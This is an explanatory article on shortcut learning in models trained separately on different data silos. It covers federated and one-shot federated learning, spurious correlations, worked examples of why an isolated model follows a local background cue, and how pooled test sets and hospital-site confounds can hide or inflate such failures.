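# Shortcut learning in models trained separately on different data silos

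## What are data silos, spurious correlations and shortcuts?

Shortcut learning is a machine-learning model's reliance on a property of its input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in other data. When several parties hold data that they cannot share, each may train a model that relies on peculiarities of its own data. *FuseFL* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two photographers. Alice photographs birds in forests, and Bob photographs birds near the sea. If each trains a model alone, the two models may learn to recognise birds by the trees or the water, and then make mistakes on pictures taken elsewhere.

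The background helps a model tell Alice's subjects apart only if forest is more common with one subject than with another within her own collection. If every picture she took showed forest, the trees would not help.

### Why data stay in silos

A data silo is a dataset that one party holds and does not share with others. Hospital data are the usual example. *The future of digital health with federated learning* (Rieke, Hancox and colleagues, 2020) explains that health data are sensitive and tightly regulated, and that deleting a patient's name and date of birth is often not enough to protect privacy, because a face can be reconstructed from a CT or MRI scan of the head. A well-curated dataset also takes time and money to build, so it has a business value that its owner may not want to give away.

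*Federated Networks for Distributed Analysis of Health Data* lists some more mundane obstacles to sharing data: unclear ownership, missing consent, incompatible file formats, and clinicians who do not know whether the law allows them to share. Das, Rafiei and colleagues (2026) say in *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* that even where pooling is legal, researchers face lengthy procedures and have to arrange storage.

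Silos also exist outside medicine. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) mentions banks that want to detect fraud together and companies that cannot move their own data between regions. The paper calls this the cross-silo setting, which typically involves 2 to 100 organisations. In the contrasting cross-device setting, the data sit on as many as ten billion phones and other devices.

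### What the parties exchange

In isolated training, Alice and Bob each train a model to completion on their own silo, without exchanging any data, model parts or gradients (the numbers a training program uses to adjust a model).

Federated learning keeps the data in place and moves the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term and the standard method, federated averaging or FedAvg. A server sends the current model to some or all of the data holders, known as clients. Each client trains that model further on its own silo and returns the new weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The server then averages them in proportion to the size of each silo. With two clients that hold n₁ and n₂ examples and return weights w₁ and w₂, the new shared model is

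w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

The next round starts from this average, so Alice resumes training from weights set partly by Bob's pictures, which she never sees. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) warns against assuming that such updates are anonymous, since an attacker may be able to infer personal information from them.

The drawback is the network traffic, because each client sends the whole model every round. For a model of size S trained over T rounds, each client sends T × S in total, and T can be in the hundreds or thousands. Tang and colleagues estimate that one transfer over a slow connection takes about 102 seconds for ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, and 194 hours for a model the size of GPT-3.

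One-shot federated learning uses a single round of communication, so each client sends to the server only once. *One-Shot Federated Learning* (Guha, Talwalkar and Smith, 2019) proposed that every client train its model to completion before sending it. The server then keeps some or all of the models as an ensemble and averages their predictions. If it also has some unlabelled data, it can train one smaller model to imitate the ensemble, which is called distillation. The survey *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (Amato, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent methods that let the server generate artificial data for distillation. *FederatedFactory* (2026) does this with generative models trained only on the clients' own data.

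Averaging models' weights just once is riskier than averaging their predictions. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The model with their averaged weights performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but better than either one when they had started from the same weights. FedAvg starts its clients from the same weights in every round.

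For shortcuts, when clients exchange information matters more than how much they exchange. In one-shot federated learning, each client trains its model in isolation, so the model has already learned any shortcuts it will pick up from the local data by the time the client sends it.

### Cues in the data, shortcuts in the model

The label is the answer a model has to give, such as "bird". A core feature is a property of the input that relates to the label in the same way in every silo, such as the shape of the bird. A cue is a property whose relation to the label differs between silos, such as the background. Cue agreement is the share of examples on which the cue points to the correct label. At a cue agreement of 0.9, a model that used only the background would be right nine times in ten.

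A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and a label that holds in some data but not in general. It is a property of the dataset. A shortcut is a trained model's decision rule that relies on such a cue. Alice's silo may therefore contain a strong spurious correlation even if her model ignores the trees and classifies by shape.

A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance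 once location no longer matched shape, because it had learned to go by location. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, could not have taken this shortcut because of its design, so whether a model learns a shortcut depends on how it is built as well as on its data.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that most usage is informal. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) treat learning spurious correlations and shortcut learning as one phenomenon. They also prove that spurious correlations can improve performance on data of the same kind as the training data, so a model that relies on the trees may work better for Alice within her own forest.

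In statistics, "spurious" can also describe any correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which do not cause each other but both depend on the phase of the moon. A model that predicted one from the other would still work wherever the moon governs both, so knowing whether a correlation is causal is not enough to tell whether it will mislead a model in a new place. With silos, the risk depends on whether the correlation changes from one silo to the next.

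Formal definitions come closer to this second concern. Németh, Fanì and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Driven Learning*, say that a class y and an attribute such as the background are spuriously correlated when, in the training data,

P(y | a) ≫ P(y) ≫ P(y | a′)

for two values a and a′ of the attribute, while the test data show no such dependence. In words, one background makes the class much more likely than usual and another makes it much less likely. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines the term as an association between a label and a non-predictive attribute that occurs with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that this leaves out perfect correlations. The omission would matter in a silo, since a perfectly correlated cue leaves a client without a single example that contradicts it.

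### How silos differ from one another

Silos can differ in more than the background. Avent and colleagues describe each silo by the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, and classify differences between silos by which part of that distribution changes.

| Difference | What varies between silos | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label skew | How common each class is, P(y) | Kangaroos live only in Australia or in zoos |
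| Feature skew | How common each kind of input is, P(x) | People write the same words with different slant and stroke width |
| Same label, different features | What the members of a class look like, P(x given y) | Parked cars have snow on them only in some regions |
| Same features, different label | Which label belongs to a given input, P(y given x) | The same phrase expresses different sentiments in different regions |
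| Quantity skew | The number of examples | A large hospital and a small one |

*A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a simpler scheme with only label, feature and quantity skew. Alice's and Bob's data differ in what the members of a class look like. Tang and colleagues call this "concept shift", but Avent and colleagues call it "concept drift" and reserve "concept shift" for silos that give the same input different labels. Alice and Bob would agree on whether a given complete picture contains a bird. Only the link between the background alone and the label differs between their silos.

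Label skew can ruin a model even when the data contain no spurious cue. If a client holds pictures of only one class, a model that always predicts that class is perfect on that client's data and useless for every other class. This fault is different from relying on a cue such as the trees, though both lower accuracy on other data. The two are easy to confuse in the literature because, according to Avent and colleagues, most early experiments with dissimilar silos created them by dividing an existing dataset by label.

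### Test sets and scores

A pooled test set combines held-out examples from all the silos. An internal test uses new data from the silo on which the model was trained, and an external test uses data from a silo not used in training. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) makes the same division for wildlife cameras, where "cis" locations appear in the training data and "trans" locations do not.

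Accuracy is the share of correct answers. AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so that 0.5 amounts to guessing. The two can disagree. Das and colleagues used survey data from 27 European countries to predict which older people were physically inactive, and scored every model on the same pooled test data:

| Training | Accuracy | AUC |
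|---|---|---|
| Isolated, one model per country (average) | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Federated | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| All data in one place | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Training on the pooled data gave the best accuracy and the worst AUC. The isolated models scored lower than the federated one on both measures, but each also had far less training data, so the gap does not prove that they had learned patterns specific to their own countries.

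An average score also depends on whose data go into it. Guha and colleagues report that their one-shot methods raised AUC by 51.5% relative to isolated models. They tested on each device's own held-out data and averaged the results over devices, which is closer to a collection of internal tests than to a pooled test. For devices with very few examples, the isolated model was only a constant guess.

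Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group, where each group combines one label with one value of the cue, or one label with one silo. For example, two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. If birds by the sea are rare in a test set, a model that misses nearly all of them can still have a high average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy will be low.

### From cows on grass to the isolation problem

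Geirhos and colleagues trace the idea of shortcut learning through several earlier terms, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people who questioned it.

The best-known example involves cows and their backgrounds. In 2018, Beery and colleagues ran photographs through a commercial image tagger. It correctly labelled a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for two photographs of cows at the shore. Beery and colleagues did not train a model for this illustration, and it included no camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) then described a hypothetical network that learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Later papers merged the two. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*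 (2020), for example, credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell camels from cows. Because the cow-and-camel network is a thought experiment, evidence for background shortcuts has to come from elsewhere.

Arjovsky and colleagues added a way to recognise a spurious correlation. They divide the training data into environments, or sets collected under different conditions. Suppose that 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country and 90% in another. The correlation between cows and green is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that it is spurious. Researchers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which discards the information about which environment each example came from.

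A small calculation in the same paper illustrates the comparison. X₁ influences Y, which in turn influences X₂. The random variation in X₁ and in Y has variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ has variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. For X₂ alone, it is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. X₂ predicts Y much more accurately in both environments, so ordinary training favours it. Only the change in its coefficient reveals that its relationship with Y is spurious, and someone with data from one environment could not detect that change.

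A silo is an environment in this sense, so a model trained in isolation sees only one. Arjovsky and colleagues built invariant risk minimization on their idea. This method looks for a representation of the input on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. It has limits even with several environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple case in which the method prefers a predictor that generalises worse. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to text, stresses that it can succeed only if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments.

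Geirhos and colleagues established the terms now used for this subject in 2020. They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and they group failures from image recognition, language and medicine under that term.

Tang and colleagues applied the idea to one-shot federated learning in 2024. One-shot methods score well below ordinary federated learning, and they attribute the gap to an "isolation problem", in which a model that trains alone easily fits the spurious correlations of its own silo. They argue that FedAvg suffers less because repeated averaging favours the features that clients have in common. Isolated models could fit spurious correlations without this explaining the gap, since label skew and small silos also lower accuracy. The argument also depends on the assumption that the test set covers every client's data,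 so that the bird predicts the label far better than the forest or the sea does.

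## Why does a model trained on one silo learn the local cue?

A cue helps a model only if it varies within the silo and correlates with the label there. So Alice's model can learn to recognise birds by the trees only if her silo also contains pictures of other things, most of them without trees in the background.

A constant background can still do harm if it changes at test time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, drew a line on every image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and made the line brighter at test time. The accuracy of an image-recognition network fell by about 27% or more because no training image had a bright line. The line was not a shortcut, since it appeared with every class.

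### The best classifier for Alice's silo

Suppose the task is to tell birds from other animals, and half the pictures in each silo show birds. The core feature, the animal's shape, points to the correct label in only 85% of pictures in each silo, because some animals are distant or half hidden. Alice's birds mostly appear in forest and her other animals mostly on the shore, so in her silo the background points to the correct label in 95% of pictures. In Bob's silo that share is q, which is low because he photographs his birds by the sea. The value of q has no effect on a model that Alice trains alone. Suppose also that shape and background are independent given the label, so a bird with a misleading background is no more likely than any other bird to have a misleading shape.

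Let c be +1 if the shape points to "bird" and −1 if it points to "other animal", and let a be the same for the background. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that a picture in Alice's silo shows a bird:

ln [P(bird | c, a) / P(other | c, a)] = c · ln(0.85/0.15) + a · ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 1.73c + 2.94a.

Each weight is the logarithm of how many times more often the feature is right than wrong. The two weights add up because the features are independent given the label, and there is no constant term because the classes are balanced.

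| Shape points to | Background points to | Share of Alice's pictures | Log-odds of bird | Chance of bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Bird | 40.75% | 4.68 | 99% |
| Bird | Other | 9.25% | −1.21 | 23% |
| Other | Bird | 9.25% | 1.21 | 77% |
| Other | Other | 40.75% | −4.68 | 1% |

Since 2.94 is larger than 1.73, the best classifier follows the background whenever it conflicts with the shape. The shape affects only the classifier's confidence. This classifier is right 95% of the time on new pictures from Alice's silo, while one that used only the shape would be right 85% of the time.

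Alice's training worked correctly, because the background is the better evidence in her silo. But the result depends on the numbers. If the pictures had two independent core features, each right 85% of the time, their combined weight would be 3.47, enough to outweigh the background whenever the two features agreed.

### Cues that are easier to learn

In many image tasks, the object alone determines the label, so a model could reach perfect accuracy without using the background. For these tasks, the calculation above doesn't explain why a model would use the background cue. Networks often use it anyway, and one explanation is that the cue is easier to learn than the object.

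Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is the share of examples on which the feature points to the correct label. For a cue, this is cue agreement. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. Researchers don't agree on how to measure availability, but many connect it with simplicity.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks would learn a simple feature or more accurate, complex ones. In their artificial data, one feature could separate the classes with a single cut, but only with 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 features could separate them perfectly, but needed six cuts. The trained networks reached about 95% accuracy. This fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature's values among the test examples, so the networks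 had learned nothing usable from the 49 perfect features. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple feature.

They repeated the test with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph: a zero with a car, or a one with a truck. Four standard networks classified these images entirely by the digit, and scrambling the photographs made no difference. Yet one of the four told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks do use the photographs in these combined images with a method that picks out the strongest components of what a network learns. The reliance on the digit therefore comes from standard training, not from a limit on what such networks can learn.

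Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real backgrounds are "simple" in this sense. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) offers some support, arguing that networks first learn whatever varies most in the raw data. In its test set of coloured digits, colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and accounted for about 25% of all the variation between images. A background that fills most of a photograph might dominate in the same way, although this experiment did not include photographs. Availability also depends on the silo. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label grows, so a high cue agreement like Alice's would make the cue both more informative and easier to learn.

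The type of network also affects which features a model learns. Paren compared Transformers, the design behind most language models, with plain multilayer networks on artificial features of adjustable difficulty. The Transformers handled noisy features better but had trouble learning complex ones, however predictive, even with plenty of data. The plain networks kept improving on complex features as the data grew. The comparison is rough because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained under different settings.

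### Few counterexamples and small samples

Simplicity cannot fully explain why a model learns the cue. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that it describes early training but does not explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later. Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks where the core feature is always right and easy to learn. They found two reasons a model still relies on the cue, both stemming from the shortage of examples that contradict it. If Alice has 1,000 pictures, only about 50 have a misleading background.

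The first cause is called geometric skew. An example's margin is the model's score for it multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so a positive margin means a correct answer. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, long training by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce the error) moves it towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. On real images, the weights needed to reach that margin with core features alone grow with the number of examples. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the cue for the 950 ordinary pictures and the core features only for the 50 exceptions.

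Let r be the size of the core-feature weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. With a cue that takes the values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight w on the cue satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. As r approaches 1, the upper bound on w falls to zero and the classifier stops using the cue.

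Statistical skew, the second cause, arises because real training stops after a finite time. At the start, every example affects the model about equally, so the first steps increase the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the cue agreement. For Alice that is 0.9. If the core feature predicts the label perfectly, later steps would undo this, but they shrink as the errors shrink, so the cue's influence relative to the core feature's decays only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The higher the cue agreement, the slower the decay.

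To separate this effect from the geometric one, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one in which a planted cue agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates add no new images to fit, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced one, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

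A small silo makes a model more likely to rely on the cue, because the model can memorise the few examples where the cue is wrong. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 artificial examples with a perfect core feature, a cue that was right 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. They made the cue's values ten times as large as the core feature's, so that even a small weight on the cue had a large effect on the prediction. The model classified all its training data correctly, but scored below 40% on new data in which the cue was right only 10% of the time. It had used the cue for most examples and fitted the exceptions by their noise, which is useless on new data. The proof behind this result holds only when the exceptions are few compared with the number of noise columns, so memorising them becomes harder as the dataset grows.

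More data does not always help, however. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A model p costs L(p) bits to describe, plus D(p) extra bits for each label it predicts imperfectly, so with N examples the learner minimises

L(p) + N · D(p).

With few examples, the penalty for complexity dominates and the model learns a simple cue. With more examples, it learns a complex core feature if that feature predicts better. With even more examples, drawn from several environments, it may learn to use complicated marks that reveal which environment an example came from. Networks trained on coloured and watermarked digits switched features in the order the theory predicts.

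In the two-silo example, Alice's model never comes to favor the shape, which is the core feature, over the background. Encoding her labels takes about 0.61 bits per picture with the shape alone, 0.29 with the background alone and 0.21 with both. Each picture she adds therefore widens the gap in total bits between the shape-only model and the other two. More data from the same silo can correct a preference for an easy cue if the core feature predicts the labels better there, but not if the cue does.

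### How selection links the background to the label

In the two-silo example, Alice's 95% was simply given. *FuseFL* sets out a causal graph of where such a number might come from. For each silo, Tang and colleagues draw

label → core feature → input ← cue.

In the causal graph, whether the animal is a bird determines its shape, and the shape and background together determine the image. No arrow connects the label and the background, and the two are independent when the data from all silos are pooled.

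Taken literally, the graph would also make them independent within each silo. But it leaves out the choice of which pictures go into which silo. Suppose there are 4,000 pictures, 1,000 of each kind, and Alice and Bob divide them as follows.

| Picture | All | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, forest | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Bird, shore | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Other animal, forest | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
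| Other animal, shore | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

Overall, half the birds and half the other animals are in forest, so the background doesn't help predict the label. In Alice's silo, a rule that predicts the label from the background is right for 1,900 of 2,000 pictures, or 95%. The same rule is right 5% of the time in Bob's silo, so here q is 0.05. The correlation comes entirely from how the pictures were divided, since nobody altered a picture or a label.

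Not every biased selection has this effect. If s is the chance that a picture of a given kind ends up with Alice, the strength of the link in her silo is

s(bird, forest) · s(other, shore) / [s(bird, shore) · s(other, forest)],

which is 361 here. It equals 1, meaning no link, whenever s is the product of one factor for the animal and one for the background. If Alice simply liked forests, her silo would have more trees. If she simply liked birds, it would have label skew. The background becomes a cue only when her choice of place depends on the animal.

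Tang and colleagues explain this somewhat differently. They say isolated models learn the cue because a client never sees the core features in other clients' data, while the cue appears often in its own small dataset. The two-silo example shows that the first condition is not necessary, since both silos contain the same core feature and it works equally well in each. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Personalized Causally Invariant Representations for Heterogeneous Federated Clients*, avoid the gap in the graph by adding variables for the client and the environment and letting the relation between cue and label change with the environment.

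### What one silo cannot reveal

Alice's pictures could have come from either of two worlds. In one, the shape indicates the correct label 85% of the time everywhere, while the background's reliability varies by place. In the other, the background indicates the correct label 95% of the time everywhere, while the shape's reliability varies. Both worlds produce the same silo, so no training method can tell them apart from that silo alone. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, likewise describe the causal relations of stable and unstable features to the label as "a priori indistinguishable".

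People can tell the core feature from the local cue because they know what the label means. If Alice's labels recorded habitats instead of animals, the trees would be the core feature. Without that knowledge, more pictures would only make the estimates of the two percentages more precise. Splitting the silo at random would not help either, since the background would predict the label correctly about 95% of the time in both halves. Splitting it by season or site might help if the percentage differed between the parts, but then the silo would contain more than one environment.

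Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how many environments invariant risk minimization needs before its condition, that the same final classifier be optimal in every environment, rules out cues. They assume bell-shaped core features and cues that combine linearly to make the input, and unlimited data from each of E environments. The cues have d dimensions, meaning that it takes d numbers to describe them. Apart from degenerate cases:

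- If E > d, every solution that satisfies the method's condition, other than a trivial one, ignores the cues.
- If E ≤ d, some solution satisfies the condition, uses the cues, and has a lower training error than the best classifier based on core features alone. The method therefore selects a solution that relies on cues.

The proof works by counting equations. A weighted combination of the cues passes the test if its best coefficient is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation that the d weights must satisfy, so a solution generally exists when there are no more environments than weights. The resulting combination appears stable across all the environments seen so far, even though it consists only of cues.

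If Alice has only one environment, a classifier that is optimal on her data is optimal in every environment she has, so the condition doesn't rule it out. The method then reduces to ordinary training and returns the classifier that follows the background. Under this theorem, one background cue would require two environments, and a silo with many local peculiarities would require many more.

In practice, fewer environments may be enough. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two were often sufficient in their experiments, and Tang, Guo and colleagues mention a later method for which the number needed grows only logarithmically. But Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when inputs depend on the features in a non-linear way, a model can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still behave like an ordinary one in a sufficiently different environment. These results don't help a client that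 has only one environment, so some methods treat each client as a separate environment.

### Can a penalty within one silo help?

Puli and colleagues propose a response that requires no data from other silos. They trace part of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training. For a score f and a label y of +1 or −1, cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(−yf)), which keeps falling as the margin yf grows. Training therefore keeps raising margins, fastest on the many examples where the cue is right. A perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. They prove that, in their linear task with more examples than input features, any classifier with equal margins on all its training data uses only the core feature.

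Margin control builds this into training by penalising large scores. One version minimises

ln(1 + exp(−yf)) + λ ln(1 + f²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested it on three datasets: celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, with gender as the cue (CelebA); land birds and water birds, with the background as the cue (Waterbirds); and online comments labelled as toxic or not, with mentions of demographic groups as the cue (CivilComments). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs.

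| Cue labels available for tuning? | Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ordinary | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Yes | Margin control | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 |
| No | Ordinary | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| No | Margin control | 74.2 | 77.9 | 66.8 |

Alice may not know which cue to look for, so the rows without cue labels are closest to her situation. Gains in those rows range from 6 to 17 points, so a purely local change can considerably reduce reliance on a cue.

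Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found a similar benefit from an even simpler change, taking larger steps during training. They link the benefit to the confident mistakes that larger steps produce on examples that contradict the cue. Puli and colleagues also saw worst-group accuracy on CelebA vary by more than 20 points with the step size and another standard setting, and suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing.

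These results assume that the core feature determines the label and that some training examples contradict the cue. The two-silo example violates the first assumption, because when shape and background disagree in Alice's pictures, the background is right 77% of the time. The penalty λ ln(1 + f²) is the same for a score of +2 as for −2, so it can shrink the model's score for these pictures but does not favour reversing its sign. Alice's model would become less confident but still follow the background. The second assumption fails if the cue always matches the label in the silo. A model that used only the background would then give every picture the same margin, so a preference for equal margins would no longer favour the core feature.

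In *Tackling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning via Loss Decomposition*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the same penalty to clients in federated learning. On retinal images divided among five clients, it raised the accuracy of FedAvg from 83.63% to 84.63% when the clients' data were alike, and from 81.13% to 81.96% when they differed most. This is weak evidence that the penalty would stop a client training alone from learning a shortcut, because these clients shared updates in each of 200 rounds, their data differed by label skew rather than a planted cue, and the gain was no larger where the data differed most.

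## When does accuracy fall on pooled test data?

A model's accuracy on a pooled test set is its accuracy in each silo, averaged in proportion to the number of test examples each silo supplies. If silo k supplies nₖ of the N examples and the model's accuracy there is Aₖ, then

A(pool) = (n₁A₁ + n₂A₂ + …) / N.

Alice's model follows the background whenever background and shape disagree, so its accuracy in any silo equals the cue agreement there, which is 95% in her own silo and q in Bob's. If the silos are equal in size, it scores (0.95 + q)/2 on the pool. A model that used only the shape would score 85% in both silos and therefore on the pool.

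| Cue agreement in Bob's silo (q) | Alice's model on the pool | Shape-only model on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 85% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 85% |
| 5% | 50% | 85% |

The shortcut therefore lowers pooled accuracy only if the pool weakens the correlation between background and label enough. Here the break-even point is q = 75%, where the background predicts the label correctly for 85% of the whole pool, as often as the shape does. Above that point, the shortcut raises pooled accuracy. In the first row, Alice's model drops from 95% on her own silo's test data to 92.5% on the pool but still scores higher than the shape-only model, so a drop between the two tests does not prove that the shortcut lowered pooled accuracy.

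The size of the silos also matters. If Alice supplied more than eight ninths of the test pictures, her model would beat the shape-only model even at q = 5%.

Each model's worst-group accuracy, its lowest accuracy on any combination of label and background, is the same in all three rows. It is 0% for Alice's model, which misclassifies every picture with a misleading background, and 85% for the shape-only model. The pooled score changes only because the share of pictures with misleading backgrounds changes.

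The last row is the kind of pool that Tang and colleagues assume when they argue that isolated training lowers test accuracy.

### Test data that keep the correlation

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained a model to find buses and trucks in images, and strengthened the link between colour and class in the training data from 0.75 to 0.9. The score for trucks then rose by 4.2% on test data with the same colour bias but fell by 21% on unbiased test data.

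*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial cues to clinical data. When an extremely strong cue reversed at test time, models trained the ordinary way did worse than chance. A comparison model trained under the test conditions scored very well, though it also relied entirely on the cue.

Many standard tests may not penalise shortcuts. In most of them, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on the shifted test data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern appears because the tests do not change the correlations enough to penalise a shortcut, rather than because harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. They derive the conditions under which a change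 in the data reveals reliance on a cue, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the pattern.

Averaging can also hide a penalty. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four datasets and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on the original four datasets and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. The researchers then searched the test images for a large subset with the lowest possible correlation, and found 55,000 images on which it was −0.60. On these images, which made up more than three quarters of the test set, models with higher accuracy on the original datasets tended to be less accurate.

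The result calls for some caution because the search was designed to find a subset with a negative correlation. However, the researchers measured the final correlation on models that were not used to select the subset. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The search was less successful on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up only 6% of the test images. A negative correlation suggests that the models share some shortcut, but does not identify the cue.

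### When recognising the silo predicts the label

A model can also score well on pooled data by recognising where each example came from. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 80% of the patients at the first have a disease, against 20% at the second. A model could identify the hospital from a mark on the scan and answer "ill" for the first and "healthy" for the second. It would reach 80% accuracy and an AUC of 0.80 on the pool without detecting any disease. Its AUC within either hospital would be 0.5, because it gives every scan there the same score. Its accuracy within each hospital would still be 80%, because the more common answer is right that often, so measuring accuracy separately for each hospital would not reveal the problem.

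Hahn, Mackey and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting alcohol dependence from multi‐site brain structural measures*, saw how large this effect can be. They predicted alcohol dependence from 150 measurements of each person's brain, such as the thickness and area of regions of its surface. They started with five sites that had both patients and healthy controls, then added three sites with patients only, and finally 16 sites with controls only. They scored each model in two ways: on a random third of the people, so that the same sites appeared in training and test, and on one of the five mixed sites held out entirely. The AUCs for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, were:

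| Training sites | Same sites in training and test | Whole site held out |
|---|---|---|
| Five mixed sites | 0.723 | 0.644 |
| With patient-only sites | 0.907 | 0.560 |
| With control-only sites as well | 0.917 | 0.636 |

Adding the patient-only sites raised the pooled score to 0.917, while the held-out score fell from 0.644 to 0.560. That drop is uncertain because the held-out scores varied widely among only five sites (standard deviation 0.189). The gap between the pooled and held-out scores is much clearer. On three new sites, the model trained on all the data scored 0.697, which is closer to its held-out score than to its pooled score. A study of pneumonia in chest X-rays, described in "What happens when a hospital trains alone?", found similar inflation in its pooled scores.

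One check is to predict the diagnosis from the site name alone. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* did this on pooled brain-scan data. For ADHD, the site gave 66.0% accuracy and the scans gave 67.4%, so the scans added almost nothing. For autism, the figures were 55.0% and 64.3%. The paper also proposes a test sample with equal numbers of cases and controls at each site, so that knowing the site would not help.

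A model that beats the site-only score can still rely partly on the site. *A Multi-Atlas Dynamic Connectivity Transformer Fused with 4D Spatiotemporal Modeling* predicted autism with 64.6% accuracy from the site alone, and concluded that its own, more accurate model was "not merely exploiting site identity". The comparison shows that the model uses something besides the site. But a model that combines the site with real signs of autism would also beat the site-only score, and would lose part of its advantage at a new site.

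When accuracy falls on sites held out of training, the cause can be unclear. In *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, accuracy reached 58% when training and test data came from the same sites, but was close to chance on sites held out entirely. According to the paper, site differences may have kept the models from learning the signs of depression, or the brain measurements may contain no usable signs.

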